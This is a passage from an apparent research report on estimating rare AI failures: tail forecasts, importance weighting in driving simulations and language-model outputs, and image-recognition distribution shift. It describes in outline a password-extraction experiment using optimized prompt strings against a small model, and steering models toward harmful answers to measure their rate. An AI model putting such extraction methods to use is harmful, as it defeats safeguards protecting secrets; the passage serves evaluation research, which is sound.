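The excess grows with the length of the forecast. In the earlier example, the score that 1 query in 100,000 reaches is exactly 0, or 37%. Schwarzer and Niekum's figures imply that the average forecast from 1,000 queries would be about 0.46, or 53%. The actual worst of 100,000 queries would average about 0.13, or 41%. In an experiment that used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, Jones and colleagues also found that the forecasts were slightly too high, and more so over longer ranges.

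The forecast tends to err on the side of caution, but an evaluator can't rely on this error as a safety margin because its size depends on the number of scores used, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecaster can remove the average excess for a straight tail by adjusting the assumed rarities. The random error would remain. For a test of 44 cases and a deployment of 891, even the best possible method that used the same ten scores in a comparable way would have a typical error about 70% as large as the original method's.

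Curvature causes a different error. The line overshoots if the scores rise more and more slowly as cases become rarer, and falls short if they rise faster and faster.

### A type of failure missing from the test

A forecast can also be far too low if the test contains no example of the most dangerous type of query. Suppose the scores in the earlier example come from ordinary queries, but 1 query in 20,000 uses an unusual wording that gets a bad answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 5% chance of including that wording, but about five of the next 100,000 queries will use it. The line will still forecast a worst case of 37%, when the actual worst case will be at least 90%.

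Fitting a more flexible curve would not solve this, because the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary queries and may carry no information about the unusual wording. If the test includes one query with that wording, the forecast becomes erratic, because a single point far above the other nine can completely change the fitted line.

Schwarzer and Niekum studied this problem in two experiments. In the first, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B received a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most user prompts used moderately effective tricks to extract the password, but about 0.3% ended in a string that a computer had optimized to make the model reveal it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these strings, while the 891 held-out prompts usually contained at least one.

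The second experiment shows that the problem also occurs outside language models. A simulated agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A test set of 96 layouts contained an average of 0.15 trap-filled ones, while the 1,920 held-out layouts contained about three. The failure score was the agent's regret, or how much worse its route was than the best possible one.

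In both experiments, the original forecasts tended to be too low, as the researchers had intended. The experiments therefore show how a missing type of failure can make the method's forecasts too low, but not how often this happens in practice.

#### Changing the system to improve the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the system itself to make its worst failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of cases into a small test set and a large held-out set, used the test set to forecast the worst held-out scores, and trained the system to reduce the forecast error. For new passwords, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, and so the typical error by a factor of nearly eight. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six.

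On the grid, the new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to reach the goal. Correcting the forecasts afterwards raised the factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

A system can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a version of the password experiment without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked the parts of each training update that would have raised a failure score. The highest leak probability then fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

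This training requires a large set of cases that already includes the rare type, so a company that has never seen the unusual wording cannot train its chatbot to behave predictably on it. The method is more useful to a developer who understands the types of failure in one setting and needs repeated forecasts from small tests in similar settings.

### Forecasts on real conversations

The forecasts were also too low on prompts that real people had written. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They based the failure score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst held-out prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

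Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 prompts from a set of 2,300 to forecast the highest probability among the other 2,050. The forecast was roughly 0.05%, about 60 times lower than the actual 3.2%. They chose this set to illustrate a large error, and it was among the worst quarter of the sets they examined. The error occurred even though the held-out group was only about eight times the size of the test set and they fitted the line to the top 50 scores, not just ten.

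Schwarzer and Niekum also used 5,000 WildChat cases to forecast the highest value among 50,000 for several other measures. On average, the forecasts were too high for reply length, a toxicity rating, a measure based on the probability of harmful words, and the average improbability of a reply's words. They were too low for the total improbability of those words, although individual forecasts for that measure varied enormously.

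Using more of the top scores did not consistently improve the forecasts. When Schwarzer and Niekum raised the number of scores from 10 to 500, the forecast for reply length went from too high to too low. The forecast for the average improbability of words was already too high, and the overestimate grew about sixfold. A setting that works for one kind of failure may make forecasts worse for another, so an evaluator needs held-out results for the specific failure being forecast.

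The results for toxic prompts are compatible with Jones and colleagues' finding that most of their forecasts were too high. They generated all the requests on each harmful subject by giving one model the same instruction. Those requests were probably more alike than prompts from many different people, which would make the test set less likely to miss a type of failure. Prompts from real users are closer to what the manager needs to forecast.

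### More queries from the same source

In nearly all of these experiments, the test and held-out cases came from the same source. The researchers generated or collected one large set, divided it at random, and forecast the larger part from the smaller. A good result shows that the method can handle a difference in scale, but not that it can handle distribution shift.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has the same limitation. It used 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with 30% as a test set to predict the risk in the held-out 70%. It calculated the chance that at least one held-out query would exceed each risk threshold from the share of test queries that did, and the predictions were reliable. But the held-out set was only a little more than twice the size of the test set. Without a fitted tail, this approach would also estimate zero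 risk above the level of the worst test query, because no test query exceeded it.

Schwarzer and Niekum ran one test with a deliberate shift, drawing the test prompts for the password game only from the mildest family of tricks and the held-out prompts from the others. The original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. Their training still reduced the error by a factor of nearly 60, but only because they could train on samples from the shifted distribution. A company can't get such samples for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

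Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, however small the Wasserstein distance between the test and deployment distributions, their extreme scores can be arbitrarily far apart at a large enough scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that the choice of prompts matters in practice. Its estimates of how often 12 language models would use extreme amounts of computing resources varied substantially between sets of prompts as well as between models.

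The forecasts also cover far fewer queries than a real release would. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means forecasting for a million times as many. That is six tenfold steps, while most of their checks covered two or three. They argue that this needs only slightly more extrapolation because the scale is logarithmic, but a longer range also allows more types of failure to appear that were too rare to be in the test.

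A company can reduce the problem by taking its test queries from past use or a small trial release, and by updating the forecast as new queries arrive. Each update would add new kinds of question and reduce how far the forecast has to extrapolate. The medical company would still have to update its forecast before the first dangerous new wording reached its users. If it suspects which wordings are dangerous, it can add them to the test, as long as it corrects for how rarely they occur.

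## Testing rare cases on purpose and correcting for their frequency

Adding many examples of a rare, dangerous wording to a test makes the raw failure rate higher than it would be in real use. A company that knows how often the wording actually comes up can correct for this with what statisticians call importance weighting, so a test full of hard cases can still support a claim about real use.

### How the weights work

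Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The evaluator draws *n* test cases according to *q* and calculates:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it passes, and the ratio *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the case's weight. If an evaluator tests a case 5,000 times as often as it occurs in real use, each failure on it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

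The estimate is unbiased, meaning that estimates from many repetitions of the whole test would average out to the true failure rate. This requires *q*(*x*) to be above zero for every case that could occur in real use and make the system fail.

The evaluator chooses *q* and so knows it, but has to get *P* from another source, such as traffic counts, a product's logs or a statistical model of how people drive.

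The same formula works for other failure scores. If *f* is 1 when the harm exceeds some level and 0 otherwise, the result is the share of real cases with harm above that level. An evaluator can use that share to calculate the chance that a given number of uses will include at least one such case. The manager of the medical chatbot would learn more from that chance than from the worst item's score.

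### A worked example

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a driverless car's trips includes an icy crossing. A random sample of 1,000 trips has only about a 10% chance of including one. Engineers therefore simulate 500 trips with an icy crossing and 500 ordinary trips. The car fails on 20 of the icy trips and none of the others, so its raw failure rate is 2%.

| | Icy trips | Ordinary trips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real trips | 0.01% | 99.99% |
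| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Failures | 20 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Estimated failures per million real trips | 4 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound, ordinary trips | | about 6,000 |

The icy failures contribute 20 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 4 failures per million trips. Allowing for chance, the true contribution is probably between 2.5 and 6 per million. Engineers who picked trips at random would need about five million to see 500 icy crossings.

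The figure of 4 per million leaves out failures on ordinary trips. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary trips without a failure only show that the failure rate on such trips is probably below 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. Ordinary trips therefore account for nearly all the uncertainty in the overall failure rate. A single failure on one of them would have raised the estimate by about 2,000 per million, 500 times as much as all 20 icy failures did. The engineers would need about 750,000 ordinary trips without a failure to show that the rate on such trips is probably below 4 per million.

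Some evidence suggests that ordinary conditions matter for real cars too. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Driving simulations

Real traffic has far more than two kinds of trip, so researchers use computers to find the dangerous ones. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six cars on about 2 km of a California motorway. One car ran the driving software under test. The other five imitated human drivers, using neural networks the researchers had trained on public recordings of highway traffic. These networks and assumed ranges for the cars' starting positions and speeds supplied *P*.

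The ideal *q* would include only cases that cause failures, in proportion to their real frequency. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so even one test would give the exact answer. But nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the failure rate. O'Kelly and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method:

1. Simulate many drives and measure how close the tested car comes to a collision in each.
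2. Select the most dangerous drives, such as the worst 1%.
3. Adjust the other cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles to make similar drives more likely.
4. Repeat, then run a final set of drives and weight the results back to *P*.

In the resulting traffic, other cars tended to box in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. Dangerous events were 2 to 20 times as common as in ordinary simulation. Each processor could also simulate driving at up to 30 times real speed, so O'Kelly and colleagues estimated that each processor could test the car 10 to 300 times as fast as road testing.

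They checked the weighted estimates for one driving system against 1.3 million ordinary simulations. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per million drives, with standard errors, for the strictest and loosest definitions of danger.

| Simulations | Strictest definition | Loosest definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million ordinary | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| 100,000 weighted | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |
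| 100,000 ordinary | 20.0 ± 14.1 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Weighting reduced the error for the rarest events but not for the more common ones. The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 simulations the researchers ran to find the dangerous traffic.

#### Larger speed-ups

Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). In their simulation, the surrounding cars drive normally except at selected moments, when one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of that move. Most moments in traffic provide no information about crashes, so the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

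On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, ordinary simulation needed 190 million drives to reach the chosen precision, while the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that normal traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million, respectively.

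To check the simulated highway results, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary drives. The car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 drives in the dangerous traffic, but in only 0.16 of every million in ordinary traffic. The test would have overstated the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000 without weights, but the weighted estimate agreed with the one from ordinary drives within the precision of the experiment. That precision was limited because the ordinary drives included only about 37 crashes, so even their crash rate could easily be off by 30%.

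A related method has since produced estimates for whole trips through a simulated town. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. The test also revealed unanticipated faults, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed. Ordinary testing could measure a rate as high as one crash every 330 miles, so the method's savings matter more for a car that drives about as safely as a person.

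Liu and colleagues checked their traffic model by comparing its simulated human drivers with real ones. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The researchers had adjusted the frequency of simulated human errors to match real crash statistics, so this check is not fully independent.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers can use the same approach on language models if they know how often each input occurs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) generated inputs by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) independently with a known probability, so they knew *P* exactly. They then estimated how often three small models would choose a particular token next.

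The study used two importance-weighting methods. One samples individual tokens more often if they push the model towards the target output. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that bring the model closer to the target. This lets it also find tokens that matter only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

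As a brute-force check, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They selected outputs with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Random sampling would almost always find no examples in that many runs, and both importance-weighting methods did much better than it.

These results are somewhat better than an evaluator could expect in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a curve they had fitted to the true probabilities of other outputs. An evaluator who couldn't run the brute-force check would not have those probabilities.

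#### Estimating failures without finding them

Importance weighting gives an estimate of zero if the search never finds a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore proposes estimating the probability from a model's internal workings. For example, suppose a model gives a catastrophic answer exactly when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Assuming the features are independent gives a probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without anyone having to find a dangerous input. But this estimate is far too low if the features always occur together, in which case the true probability is 1%.

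Wu and Hilton tested a version of this idea. They split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined each first part with every second part. This produced about 4.3 billion artificial samples from 65,536 real ones. The method did better than random sampling but worse than importance weighting.

They still think the approach is worth pursuing, because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model turns each input into a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Real failures may have no such structure. A later method comes with guarantees, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that they apply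 to random networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, not to trained language models.

### Rare answers to the same question

A language model can also give a rare harmful answer to a common question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how often this happens by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily. To correct for the alteration, it weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Researchers with access to the model can calculate both probabilities exactly, so they don't need any data about the outside world.

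The researchers made the altered version by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the difference while the model generated an answer. If the change is too large, the altered version mostly gives answers that the original model would almost never give, which makes the estimates erratic. To avoid this, they mixed in some of the original model's word choices or let the original model take over after the first part of the answer.

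One study tested five models on 313 harmful requests. For most requests, an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers agreed with one from 10,000 ordinary answers. The study reports that weighting needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy.

The brute-force check cannot confirm the smallest weighted estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion. If a request draws no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. The researchers left such requests out of the comparison.

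The estimates also apply only to the exact wording tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for a paraphrase that another model wrote without trying to make the request more effective. The weights correct for how often the model gives each answer, but not for how often people ask each question, and the test questions came from a benchmark. The estimates also include any mistakes by the AI judge that decided which answers were harmful.

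*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an altered one. The method periodically gives more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seem likely to become harmful.

### Telling 99.9% from 99.999%

A model with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 errors in a million answers, and one with 99.999% accuracy makes 10. A benchmark of 1,000 questions is hardly enough to distinguish them. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million answers to measure an error rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

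In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needed less testing. They turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. A model answered each version several times, and they counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

The failures were highly concentrated in certain values. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values, tested them more often, and then reweighted the results as if every version had been equally likely to be tested.

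Most savings were between 1- and 17-fold, and they were larger when failures were rare and concentrated on a few values. The largest was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where most failures involved the number 35. On that template, the method saved almost nothing when the researchers took the majority of 4 answers instead of 16, because random mistakes then made up more of the failures.

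For the brute-force check, Kim and colleagues drew a billion samples from their stored answers. They repeated the weighted estimate 100 times and reported savings only for settings in which about 99% of the 99% confidence intervals contained the brute-force figure. The check shows that the weighting works on the stored pool, but that pool held only 16 to 40 answers per version, and the check doesn't show how well they represent fresh answers.

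The method distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%. Both rates are well above the 0.001% that "five nines" allows. When a model had no failures on a template, the researchers could only give an upper limit of about 0.0005% on its failure rate, calculated from a million unweighted samples.

The researchers calculated these percentages as if every version of a problem were equally likely, because they had defined the set that way and had no data on how often users ask each version. The percentages are therefore not failure rates in real use. If users asked about 2/7 more often than other fractions, gpt-oss-20b would fail more often than the template's figure suggests.

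### When the correction goes wrong

#### Wrong frequencies

An error in *P* changes the result by the same factor. If icy crossings occur on 1 in 1,000 trips instead of 1 in 10,000, they cause 40 failures per million trips instead of 4. Errors can also multiply in a traffic simulation, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights at each moment. If a crash requires three unusual moves and the model doubles the probability of each, the crash gets eight times the weight it should.

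O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates mean little unless researchers can estimate real traffic behaviour well. Their recordings showed people driving among other people, and people may drive differently near a driverless car. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, a later paper by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, assumes that *P* is known. They point out that every failure then lies within the modelled domain "by definition", so the method cannot reveal anything outside it. With the wrong frequencies, a search can still find dangerous situations for engineers to fix, but it cannot reliably show how much each one matters.

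#### Failures the search does not reach

Suppose the engineers testing for ice haven't thought about low sun, which affects 1 in 5,000 trips and makes the car fail on 10% of them. Low sun would cause 20 failures per million trips, five times as many as ice, but the 500 ordinary tests would have only about a 1% chance of including one of these failures. If the engineers repeated the whole set of tests 100 times, they would estimate 4 failures per million about 99 times and about 2,000 per million once. These estimates average to the correct figure of 24, so the method is unbiased even though almost every estimate is far too low.

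A search can also produce more failures and still give a worse estimate of the failure rate. Feng and colleagues tried a version of their training in which the network learned from traffic it was controlling. Crashes became much more common during training, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing 10% to 50% of their test cases from the original distribution. This keeps the weights from becoming extreme and gives every case some chance of appearing, but a rare failure may still not appear.

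#### Differences between the simulator and the world

A simulator may leave out the cause of a failure. An earlier test of Autoware, in *TeraSim* (2025), estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. The simulator gave the software exact information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the estimate could not include crashes that happen because a car fails to detect something. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. Their simulation therefore included no icy crossings, and weighting the results could not correct for that.

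*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticizes rare-event simulations for often using simplified traffic models, which can make the results less realistic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that some researchers report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. Checking a weighted estimate against millions of ordinary simulations would not show whether the simulator is realistic, because both use the same one.

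### Why an ordinary benchmark has no weights

For an ordinary benchmark, evaluators usually know neither *P* nor *q*, so they cannot calculate a question's weight. Experts wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam rather than drawing them from a distribution with known probabilities, and nobody has measured how often chatbot users ask each one.

Even good data on users would not fully solve the problem, because no weighting can restore the questions that the organisers screened out.

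A company can do better if it plans how to weight the results before testing. The makers of the medical chatbot could use their logs to estimate how often people ask about each type of illness or medicine, then draw extra questions at random from the rare, dangerous types. They would also need enough ordinary questions to put an upper limit on the estimated failure rate for common cases.

The company could even use the hardest item this way. The chatbot gave a dangerous answer to its worst question 4 times in 100. If new answers confirmed that rate and 1 in 10,000 user queries were that question, it would account for 4 dangerous answers per million queries, the same contribution as the icy crossings. The company would need records of real use to find the 1 in 10,000 figure, because the benchmark provides only the 4%.

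## Image recognition: harder test sets and field use

Image recognition researchers have often tested the same models on an ordinary set of images and then on a harder or different one. These experiments test whether results on one set of cases carry over to another, which is part of the inference from a benchmark to real use.

### Four harder test sets

Much of this work starts from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version covers 1,000 classes of object. Its test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, so Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a harder set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs of 200 of the classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and tested two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on them. They discarded a photograph if either version recognised the object in any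 of ten crops or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925. A second filter limited how often any one mistake could appear, which left 1,452, and graduate students chose 80 clear ones from these.

A newly trained ResNet-50 recognised 2.17% of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A. The students recognised about 90% of them, and ordinary classifiers recognise about 90% of normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The best score among models not used in the filtering was 28.2%, so the photographs exposed weaknesses that many models shared.

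ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, consists of ordinary ImageNet test photographs altered with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, each at five strengths. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% on the original photographs to an average of about 39% on the corrupted ones.

For ObjectNet, also from 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, at unusual angles and in unusual places. On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later critic found possible errors in the labels, but that a substantial drop remained after allowing for them.

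WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released in 2021, is a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications. A standard model for finding cancer in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on slides from hospitals in its training data and 70.3% of the time on slides from a new hospital. Some of the datasets score a model by its performance on the group it handles worst. In one of these, a text task on detecting toxic comments, a standard model's accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on its worst group.

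Newer models have largely caught up on the sets derived from ImageNet. In 2022 Google's CoCa, trained on billions of images, scored 90.2% on ImageNet-A and 82.7% on ObjectNet. In 2023 Meta's DINOv2 scored 28.2 on ImageNet-C's own error scale, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50. Progress on WILDS is harder to summarise because its tasks differ so much. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says WILDS showed that large gaps persist on natural shifts even for methods that excel on artificial ones.

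The quick progress on ImageNet-A is partly due to how its makers chose the photographs, which they filtered using ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that those less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that point, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On test sets not filtered against a model, accuracy initially fell less, but later models regained it more slowly. A model's score on filtered items therefore depends heavily on whether it is better than the model used to filter them.

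### Accuracy on the line

A large drop in accuracy can still be predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted test images. They first converted each accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

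For many kinds of shift, the converted scores fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Ordinary images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A remake of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A remake of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
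| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region of the world, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the type of model, its settings or the amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it. The satellite result is the most encouraging for predicting a worst case, because its shifted score is the accuracy in the region where the model did worst.

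Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why a line might appear. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points, and a classifier draws a flat boundary between them. A shift moves the clouds closer together by a factor α, spreads them out by a factor γ, and pushes them in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random push almost certainly runs nearly parallel to the boundary and so hardly matters. This gives:

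Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

Miller and colleagues simulated a shift with α/γ = 0.7. With that value, the formula gives these failure rates:

| Ordinary failure rate | Shifted failure rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 24% | 1.5 times |
| 2.3% | 8.1% | 3.5 times |
| 0.13% | 1.8% | 13 times |

The most accurate model still has the lowest failure rate after the shift, but its ordinary test score is the most misleading guide to that rate. A company whose model fails about 1 in 750 times on an ordinary test could see it fail about 1 in 55 times in use, even if the model lies exactly on the line.

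The line also describes only averages. A model could fail on the image where an error has the most serious consequences and still fall on the line, and two models at the same point on the line could fail on different images.

### When the relation weakens or reverses

In the mathematical model, accuracy under a shift may no longer follow ordinary accuracy in a straight line if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift. ImageNet-A was built in a similar way, by keeping only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong.

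Image recognition models can also fail after an ordinary change, such as a move to a new hospital. Miller and colleagues trained many models on the WILDS tissue slides. Among those with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. A new hospital choosing between these models would learn almost nothing from their scores at the familiar hospitals.

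One reason for such failures is that models learn shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and may then call any animal on grass a cow. The shortcut raises accuracy on ordinary images but lowers it when the background changes. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models that are more accurate on the original data do worse when the data changes.

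Popular test sets may hide this problem. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these sets show accuracy on the line because they leave out the changes that would make shortcuts fail. If so, the pattern partly reflects which test sets researchers have built.

A shortcut can also lower accuracy on part of a test set while average accuracy on unfamiliar data still rises with ordinary accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per task and searched for groups of images on which the more accurate models did worse. They chose the images using some of the models and checked the result on others. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on chest X-rays from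 an unfamiliar source was 0.86 across all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest.

The reversed group made up about three-quarters of the chest X-rays, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and 6% of a set of sketches. Because the method searches for reversals, it shows that they exist but doesn't show that any hospital will see mainly such patients. The relation also stayed positive for models that combine vision and language, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00, although those models may have seen the test images in training.

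A model's ordinary accuracy predicts its average results very well, but it had a correlation of nearly zero with results on the hardest images, those that the most models got wrong. This is partly to be expected, since results cannot vary much on images that almost every model fails, and wrong labels would have the same effect.

Hard images may also be a poor substitute for unfamiliar ones. *OODBench* (2026) tested this for vision-language models using COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The models' patterns of failure correlated above 0.9 between different samples of hard COCO images, but at −0.65 between hard images and unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who studied only the hard images would have misjudged where the models failed on unfamiliar ones.

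### Artificial damage and natural change

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce, so it would be useful if models that learned to handle them also handled natural changes. To test this, Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from general ability. Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on both sets, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

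Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under a shift minus the accuracy the line predicts from its ordinary score. If the line predicts 70% and the model scores 73%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set with new photographs. For tiny pixel changes computed to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Only training on larger and more varied image collections helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it cut the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

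Hendrycks and colleagues saw the same thing on ImageNet-A. Training on images with the textures of paintings greatly improves results on artificially corrupted images, but it raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-A score by only 0.13 points. There are exceptions. Taori and colleagues report that combining two methods for distorting training images gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects.

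A newer study of a different task, labelling every pixel of a street scene, was more favourable. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' accuracy under artificial corruptions with their accuracy in real bad weather and darkness, and found correlations between 0.69 and 0.86. But it did not adjust for how accurate each model was on ordinary images. A generally better model will tend to do better on both kinds of corrupted image, which could produce a high correlation even if training against artificial fog did nothing for real fog. The two results are therefore compatible, because artificial corruptions may rank models reasonably well even if a gain on them is weak evidence of a gain in natural conditions.

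The ranking also depends on using many corruptions together. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found that the average over all the artificial corruptions closely tracked results in real bad conditions. Artificial snow alone also tracked them closely, but artificial fog and changes in brightness tracked them only weakly. An evaluator who used only the corruption that a model handled worst could easily have picked an uninformative one.

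### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Taori and colleagues cite retinal screening for diabetic eye disease as a typical case in which good laboratory accuracy did not carry over to the field. In the best-known study of this, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues observed a Google system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system either graded each photograph or rejected it as too poor to grade.

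In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Pupils are smaller in a bright room, which makes it harder to photograph the retina clearly. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, and slow internet connections delayed screening for others.

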